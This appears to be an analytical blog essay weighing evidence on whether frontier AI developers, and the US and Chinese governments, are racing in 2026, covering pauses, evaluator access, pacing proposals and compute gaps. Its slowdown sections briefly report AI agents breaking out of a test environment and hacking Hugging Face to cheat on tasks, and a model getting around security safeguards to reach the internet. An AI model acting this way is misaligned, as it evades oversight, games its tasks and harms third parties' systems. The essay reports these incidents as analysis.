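In late 2026 the two developers with the clearest clauses about rivals gave outsiders more access, the opposite of what we would expect if competition were steadily squeezing out safety tests. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have access much like that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

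OpenAI had already tightened its internal rules in August, when it began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also slowed some training while it improved its safeguards. These changes and METR's three and four weeks of access in 2025 make a continuous decline in safety testing since GPT-4 unlikely. This evidence does not rule out hurried tests of particular models, and it does not cover Google or xAI.

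Access to a company also doesn't guarantee time to test its models. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic may learn a great deal about its procedures and still get a new model only ten days before launch. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but considers it inadequate. Having evaluators on site doesn't settle whether that culture is adequate.

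OpenAI's announcement came about a month after Anthropic's, so rivalry may have contributed, since companies can compete to look trustworthy to customers and governments. But both companies could equally have been preparing the agreements for months, or responding to the same worries about their newest models.

Evaluators with this kind of access could collect the evidence that outsiders lack by recording how many days of testing a developer plans for each model and what reason it gives for any change. If a developer cut a 30-day plan to 18 days in the week after a rival's launch but left its plans for smaller models unchanged, that would be much better evidence of racing than anything in the table.

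## What happens when one developer slows down

The best test of whether developers react to each other is a shock that hits only one of them. Such shocks were rare in AI before 2026. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models and paused some of their work, and the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for nearly three weeks.

### What a slowdown can reveal

If developers are racing, we would expect none of them to want to stop alone, some to offer to stop if the others do, and the rest to change pace when one stops. If they are growing in parallel, we would expect the others to carry on as before.

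A developer's refusal to stop unilaterally is poor evidence of a race, since a developer that ignores its rivals has no reason to stop either. An offer to slow down if rivals do the same is better evidence, because a developer that wanted to slow down and didn't care about its rivals could do so without asking what they planned. If one developer does slow down, a change in its rivals' pace would also be evidence, whether they speed up or relax.

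Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables help interpret offers to slow down. In the first table, a party would gain from an enforced deal to stop racing but would break an unenforced one. In the second, reassurance that the other side will stop is enough for a party to stop too. So a developer that asks for legal limits on everyone either doubts that its rivals would keep a promise or doubts that it would keep one itself.

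For each slowdown, a researcher should compare rivals' releases, spending guidance, hiring and public promises in the months before and after. Promises usually appear first but are the least reliable evidence. The researcher should also consider what the developer stopped. If it delays a sale but keeps training, its rivals may gain customers without improving their relative position in research.

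### Models withheld from customers

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

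Anthropic was holding back sales but not research, and its rivals now knew that such a model was possible. A racing rival had reason to hurry, either to catch up or to serve the customers Anthropic had turned away. SwiftAlerts found a burst of Google releases that spring, but it may not have been such a response. Google's May conference could also explain it, and anything launched within weeks of April must have been nearly ready beforehand. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

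Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. The withdrawal is the closest AI competition has come to a one-sided shock, because the decision came from outside the company.

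The slowdown wasn't very one-sided, though, because the government went on to restrict OpenAI's models too, as Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. GPT-5.6 came out in July, but OpenAI had first limited its release at the government's request, so the date is poor evidence of what OpenAI would have chosen. Google and xAI would make a better comparison only if neither expected similar restrictions.

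The order also left rivals very little time to respond, because Anthropic's models were back after 19 days. OpenAI took 23 days to answer Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2, even though that model was already nearly finished. The order didn't stop Anthropic from training new models either, so a rival worried about its next one had no more reason to relax in June than in May.

### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of that development. The signatories are better placed than outsiders to judge this pressure, but they are a self-selected group, and colleagues who felt no such pressure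 had no equivalent statement to sign.

The next month OpenAI slowed down alone. A group of its AI agents had broken out of a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their tasks. OpenAI was also worried about Astra's hacking capabilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release. On 18 August OpenAI gave the Hugging Face hack and Astra's capabilities as its reasons for strengthening its safeguards. It also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

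Anthropic did not seem inclined to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. That would be consistent with parallel growth, but also with a competitor that welcomed the extra lead.

Then on 1 September, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its in-house tests, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic connected these steps to three incidents it had disclosed in July, not to OpenAI's announcement.

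Both companies slowed down because their agents had done things nobody asked them to do. This is parallel growth in reverse, since each company was responding to a shared cause and not to the other company. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' statement for both pauses. If they are right, pressure from staff was another shared cause.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most powerful models. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, so the company was clearly watching its rivals, but it still stopped once the problem was serious enough.

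### The September calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had been improving drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do.

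Amodei proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this immediately, whatever others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. The third step was a global agreement, though Parekh wrote two days later that Washington and Beijing had both turned down the idea.

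Rivals answered within a day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. The heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also backed a slower pace. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

Anthropic attached no condition to its promise to let evaluators in, but it made slowing down depend on others. Rivals could hardly exploit the access it gave evaluators, but they could easily exploit a slowdown. We would expect a company that thought it was in a race to divide its promises this way. Amodei said openly that acting together would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes both companies as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither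 wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

OpenAI kept its promise in November, when it announced agreements with four evaluators. Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would match Anthropic's scheme, so the similarity looks like a real move toward caution in response to a rival rather than a coincidence.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this effect a "Race to the Top". To encourage it, Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic's example influences its rivals, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads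 them to race too.

Agreeing on the pace itself has been harder. In October Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. OpenAI has since suggested setting thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses much of what models gain from extended reasoning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). Without a measure that works for every developer, none can tell whether a rival has slowed down, and none has to honor a conditional offer to slow down.

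### Permission to coordinate

Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

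The request for a waiver fits the race explanation, because a developer that ignored its rivals would not need permission to coordinate with them. But a cartel would make the same request, since companies that hold back a new product together can charge more for the old one. An industry-wide slowdown also tends to preserve the companies' current ranking. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company calling for restraint was ahead at the time and preparing to go public. Altman's agreement is harder to explain as an attempt to preserve that ranking, but a company that is behind also gains if the leader slows down.

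The lawsuit is weak evidence about motives, since it contains the plaintiffs' account of what the executives meant. But from 18 September it gave any company that wanted a joint pause a legal reason not to announce one, so the lack of a joint pause is not much evidence that the companies didn't want it. If the case goes far enough, the companies may have to hand over internal plans from before and after 12 September, which would show whether any of them changed pace because of a rival.

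### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, adds that the delay will continue if Anthropic hasn't met its safety standards by January.

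Anthropic also announced an experiment. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic took both steps even though no rival had agreed to match either, which a developer in a race is supposed to refuse to do. Yet Amodei judged the size of the delay by how close the rivals were. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts the passage in which he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". This suggests that Anthropic would be willing to wait longer if it had a bigger lead, as its safety policy also implies.

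Anthropic will accept a 14-day wait on its own, but Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company, which is at least 46 days longer. Part of that difference may be due to wariness of an untested rule, since Amodei called the shorter wait a first small step. But if the rest is there because rivals would use the time to get ahead, it is one of the few figures anyone has for how much competition reduces caution.

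OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people and called for shared safety standards, partly so that careful companies would not fall behind. OpenAI cited its September pause as an example of its own restraint. The essay probably took more than a few hours to write, so OpenAI may have been preparing it already.

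By 5 December, five days after the announcement, it was too early to expect rivals to have changed their spending or hiring. Part of the delay had also passed before Amodei disclosed it to competitors. The next useful evidence will be the companies' spending guidance early in 2027, and whether OpenAI or Google moves a launch into the gap left by Anthropic's delay.

### How six weeks becomes three days

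The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up its own development. The effect is small because the delay stops a training run but not research. Anthropic's staff keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find.

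An invented example shows how Anthropic could recover most of the time lost by delaying a training run. Suppose better methods add one point a day to whatever model Anthropic trains next. A run begun in November produces a model worth 100 points, and a run begun 42 days later produces one worth 142 because it includes the improvements made during the delay. The real loss is the new model's help with research during those six weeks. If that help would have made research 5% faster, the loss is 5% of 42 days, or about two days. Lifland thinks the group's own estimate is slightly too low.

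A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delay isn't longer because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

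Critics have taken such numbers as proof that Anthropic isn't giving up much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate and thinks the company should stop altogether.

The length of a delay affects how much reason a rival has to react. If two developers are three months apart, a six-week delay is nearly half the gap, while a three-day delay is about 3% of it. A rival that accepted Lifland's estimate would have no reason to change its plans. Still, a delay can hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research, because customers compare the models they can buy that month.

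### Other reasons to pause

If the pause barely sets Anthropic back, it can't show that Anthropic is willing to lose ground. Moving more than 100 people off frontier work is a bigger sacrifice, because Anthropic won't recover the research they would have done when January comes.

Some of the timing also suggests marketing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in June Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier research, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the November delay. But AI shares fell after the September calls, and Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay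 OpenAI's share sale. Investors may dislike an industry-wide slowdown but not mind a six-week pause at one company, which would make a short pause by a single company the least financially damaging kind to announce.

A company that had run short of chips might also delay a training run and give safety as the reason. This is plausible for Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power from cloud companies that have had more orders than they can fill. But the staff that Anthropic moved included people who work on inference (running finished models), and part of that work is getting more out of each chip. A company short of chips would want them to stay where they were, which counts against this explanation. The METR staff inside Anthropic could check whether the chips meant for the November run stood idle or went to paying customers.

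Rivals may need more than a few weeks to react. A large training run that started in October will probably continue whatever Anthropic does in November. The lack of visible change in their pace is therefore only slight evidence for parallel growth. Outsiders could probably expect to see rivals' training respond only if a pause lasted several months and was public from the first day.

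## Whether the United States and China are racing to advanced AI

When American developers called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump refused because of China. TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States was "leading China on AI" and that "I want to keep it that way". His refusal rests on two claims: that both governments are trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first, and that each is going faster, or accepting more risk, because of the other.

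The claim that the United States and China are racing to advanced AI is about their governments. Chinese and American companies already compete for customers, and they could continue for decades without either state trying to build AGI. Governments don't train the leading models themselves, but they speed up AI by paying for it, finding land and power for data centres, or relaxing rules. They also keep chips away from rivals.

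### What a race between states would look like

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state racing to AGI would prioritize avoiding rules that slow its own developers and trying to slow its rival's developers. Four more possible signs of a race come from the Manhattan Project: an explicit goal, a large central budget, resources gathered in a few places, and secrecy.

Most of these policies have ordinary explanations too. A government may fund AI to raise productivity, or drop a safety rule because companies asked it to. Export controls are more informative, because they cost a country's own exporters money and make little sense unless the country has a rival in mind. Even then, the government may be worried about the rival's army rather than its progress towards AGI.

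The table gives dated evidence for and against the claim that each government is racing.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | For: an AI plan titled "Winning the Race" (July 2025). Against: officials also define winning as market share | For: a clause on AGI in the Five-Year Plan (March 2026). Against: the plan puts the use of AI in industry first |
| Central funding | For: an official commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project (2024). Against: companies pay for most data centres (2026) | For: a reported $532 billion investment plan (September 2026). Against: no sign of an AGI project (2025) |
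| Concentration of computing power | For: the world's largest AI data centre (2026). Against: competing companies own the biggest sites | For: rapid growth at Huawei's Horinger site (2025–26). Against: hundreds of large data centres (2023) |
| Secrecy | For: no public details of the model-testing framework (November 2026). Against: researchers still moved between countries (July 2025) | For: Alibaba's strongest model stays closed (late 2026). Against: other leading developers publish theirs |
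| Export controls | For: limits on chips for data centres that Chinese companies use abroad (November 2026). Against: permission to sell H200 chips (December 2025) | For: draft controls on 23 AI technologies (October 2026). Against: an exemption for technology already public |
| Safety rules | For: Trump's refusal to slow down (September 2026). Against: government access to models before release (June 2026) | For: safety reports for only 3.6% of model releases (2021 to September 2026). Against: official guidance on loss of control (September 2026) |

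### China's stated goals

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, sets out the government's aims to 2030. In it, the government undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But it reads the word "explore" as a hedge, and suggests that Beijing isn't yet convinced that current methods are the only way to AGI. The clause takes up less than half a sentence in the 140-page plan, according to the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*.

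The term translated as "AGI" in China's five-year plan may not refer to AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that the Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and doesn't necessarily have the connotations of the English "AGI". In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a commenter notes that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and prefers to translate it as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Under that translation, the Chinese government wants software that can do many different jobs, as nearly every government does.

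A second phrase in the plan, "extraordinary measures", sounds more like a race. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China is pledging such measures to support its bid for global leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields. But Trivium China places the phrase in the plan's section on technological self-reliance. Leadership depends on what rivals do, whereas a country that had lost access to the best chips would want to manage without American suppliers even if it had no interest in AGI.

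Most of the plan's AI content is about putting the technology to use. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing is prioritizing broad deployment across the economy over an exclusive focus on the most advanced models. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the central government's tone "remarkably subdued", at a time when Chinese developers were behind seven of the world's 28 highest-scoring language models. *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, by Arcesati, includes robots and humanoids among the planners' big bets, and these are not an obvious shortcut to superintelligence.

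Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent. They also saw no sign of a major investment in an AGI project like the Manhattan Project. The government was instead promoting AI adoption through its AI+ Initiative.

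Chinese discussion has changed since then. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it contains no call to slow down. Chinese company leaders are also talking openly about AI that improves itself. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

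The blogger has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If officials come to share the companies' expectations, the 2025 findings will be out of date. But a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to fear a race as well as to join one, and Chinese companies can pursue self-improving AI even if the state hasn't asked them to.

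### Chinese money, rules and export controls

*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports the largest funding figure, $532 billion of planned investment over five years. The money would support the Chinese industry ministry's target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) The article is weak evidence for so large a figure, and it is unclear how much of the money would come from the central government. Even if the figure is accurate, it averages about $106 billion a year, a seventh of what Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet planned to spend in 2026.

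The Chinese state has also tended to spread computing power across many sites. Its "East Data, West Computing" project had a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large or very large data centres in 2023, a year into the project. Such a network suits factories, hospitals and local governments, but anyone trying to train the world's most powerful model would want the best chips in a few enormous sites.

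China's safety rules are getting stricter on paper. In September 2026, officials released version 3.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. They have since announced plans for legislation covering the technology's whole life cycle. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) also reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card with independent tests and that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. But developers published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026.

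New rules are only weak evidence that a government isn't sacrificing safety for speed. A rule slows a developer only if someone enforces it, and Chinese regulation has long been used to control what citizens read. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese models go through government review before public release. A review for political content delays a launch but doesn't reduce the risk of losing control of the AI.

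China's clearest move toward racing came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. A state guarding a lead in a race to AGI would be unlikely to let its developers publish their best models for Americans to download. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed, but a company can do that just to make people pay.

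### American goals, rules and export controls

American officials speak of a race far more readily than Chinese officials do. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The year before, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But companies still pay for most American data centres, and they compete with each other. According to Epoch AI, the sites that have ranked as the world's largest data centre since 2024 include ones connected to Anthropic and Amazon, to Microsoft, and to Meta. If the government were racing as it did for the atomic bomb, it would probably have pooled these companies' resources.

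Trump gave China as the reason for refusing to slow down, but that is weak evidence on the counterfactual question because he showed little sign of wanting to slow down anyway. In the same remarks, he blamed "very negative forces" for the opposition to AI and dismissed the fears behind it. Someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary would have little reason to regulate AI even if China stopped developing it.

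His administration has nevertheless placed some limits on American developers. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, given the restrictions the government placed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer. A government trying to win a race would have reason to avoid slowing its companies down, but these steps also give its agencies an early look at models with strong hacking abilities, so they aren't clear evidence against racing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) shows that, as of early November, outsiders could not examine how the framework worked.

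Chip policy has gone back and forth. In December 2025 the administration cleared the way for Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a commercial reason for an earlier reversal, saying the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to restart Chinese shipments of essential materials. A government that expected those chips to decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to trade them for materials.

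On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, as Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, because American officials think chips are more likely to be diverted to China from those countries. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule also rescinds a worldwide licensing rule from the Biden years. The rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysian and Thai data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026).

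US efforts to police data centres in Malaysia are hard to explain without reference to China, so the controls are good evidence that Washington cares about the gap between the two countries. They are weaker evidence that it is racing, because a country can try to slow a rival down without going faster or accepting more risk itself.

### How far apart the two countries are in computing power

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) first uses satellite images of the campus's roofs. The number and size of the cooling units show roughly how much heat each building can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. Blurred fans show which buildings are running. Huawei's estimated chip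 sales then suggest which chips are inside.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, with the combined performance of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's capacity could be as low as 36,000 H100s or as high as 141,000, which would be between about 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

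In Epoch AI's data, the world's largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Horinger reached that level two years later, in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have 141,000 in early 2028. The largest American site passed that figure by February 2025, so the lag would grow to at least three years. But Horinger is expanding quickly. Its first AI building began operating in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents, and the campus had more than four times as many 14 months later.

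Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, estimates this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, nearly as much as Colossus 2. That capacity is presumably scattered over many sites and customers, and the Chinese government doesn't control the buildings. Rented chips can keep Chinese developers competitive, but they would be poorly suited to a national AGI project because Washington can cut them off.

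China's advantage is electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a huge expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States. Plentiful power makes less efficient chips affordable to run, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they attribute much of Huawei's difficulty in expanding to export controls.

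### Whether China is holding back or held back

A country with a seventh or a tenth of its rival's computing power might not be racing, or it might be racing but held back. Chinese developers clearly want more computing power than they have. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model. In January 2026, people in the industry were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

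After Washington allowed H200 chip sales to China, however, Beijing required Chinese companies to seek approval before buying. Graylin writes that, as of spring 2026, Lutnick's remarks suggested that none had been sold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

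If Chinese leaders had believed that AGI might arrive within three years and that whoever got it first would dominate the world, holding up those purchases would have been reckless. The delay is the best evidence that the Chinese state was not sprinting towards AGI in early 2026, but it doesn't rule out a slower race. Beijing may have wanted to guarantee orders for Huawei because it believed a domestic chip industry would matter more in ten years than H200s would now. It may also have feared depending on a supplier that had already cut it off once.

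China's emphasis on adoption is an imperfect guide to its aims. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the direction of Chinese AI to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's priorities. A country without enough chips to compete at the frontier might decide that the frontier isn't that important. China's interest in factories and robots would then be partly a result of American policy, and could fade if chips became plentiful. Beijing's hesitation when more chips were on offer in the H200 episode is evidence against this, but one episode under one set of trade negotiations can't settle the question.

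### The chip controls as a one-sided shock

American chip controls slow China while leaving American developers' own supply of chips largely unchanged, so they seem to offer a way to test whether those developers are reacting to China. If they were hurrying because of China, they might have eased off once the controls began to slow it. Instead, the four big American technology companies kept increasing their capital spending, and their guidance for 2026 is almost five times what they spent in 2023. That fits the evidence that these companies are thinking mainly about customers and each other.

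The test is much less useful for the US government, which imposed the controls itself, partly because it was worried about Chinese AI. The same worry could make it hurry in other ways. Americans who believed in the race may also have concluded that the controls were failing, especially after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

The controls also can't show whether China reacts to American progress. They limit what Chinese developers can do, so a slower pace afterwards is evidence about their chip supply, not their motives. China's drive for self-reliance is plainly a response to the United States, but to losing a supplier rather than to American progress. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) also points out that official ambitions in high technology go back decades, well before the controls.

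To test whether China is racing, we would need a setback on the American side. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came closest, but they were too short. The November rule on overseas data centres may provide a better test. The forecast reported by ServerNews, made three weeks before the rule, predicted that Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s abroad by the end of 2027. If that supply shrinks and Beijing then tells companies to buy every H200 they can, China will look much more like it is racing under constraints than it did in the spring. If Beijing tells them to wait for Huawei's chips, the case that there is no race gets stronger.

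### The dispute over China's aims

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or acting, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They note less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom have commercial reasons to promote it. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) similarly describes Chinese officials as focused on domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

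Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks the two countries are pursuing different goals. He compares them to players in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his comparison, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China is collecting hares, which are practical applications. The comparison is awkward because American developers don't need China's help to build superintelligence. They may need it to build superintelligence safely, since careful work in one country offers little protection from careless work in the other.

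People who believe China is racing point first to how fast it has caught up. DeepSeek surprised the American industry in January 2025, and Graylin himself estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3% in October, though a state newspaper has reasons to flatter Chinese models. But fast progress doesn't show that the government is directing it. We would expect a state racing to AGI to know about its best laboratory, yet by Graylin's account neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek was doing before its models became famous.

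The second argument is about distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) mentions accusations of large-scale distillation against Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of the practice, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Graylin replies that most laboratories distil from each other. In the headline of its editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), China Daily accuses the United States of distilling Chinese models too.

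If the distillation accusations are true, a halt in American development would slow Chinese developers, because they would have no new American models to learn from. This looks like racing on the counterfactual test, but companies that depended on American models without racing would slow down too. Distillation shows that Chinese companies depend on American progress and want to keep up with it cheaply. It is an unlikely strategy for reaching superintelligence first, since it works best when somebody else is ahead. The USCC also notes that Chinese leaders have pressed companies less about how they train models than about using Chinese hardware, so there is little sign that the state is directing the distillation.

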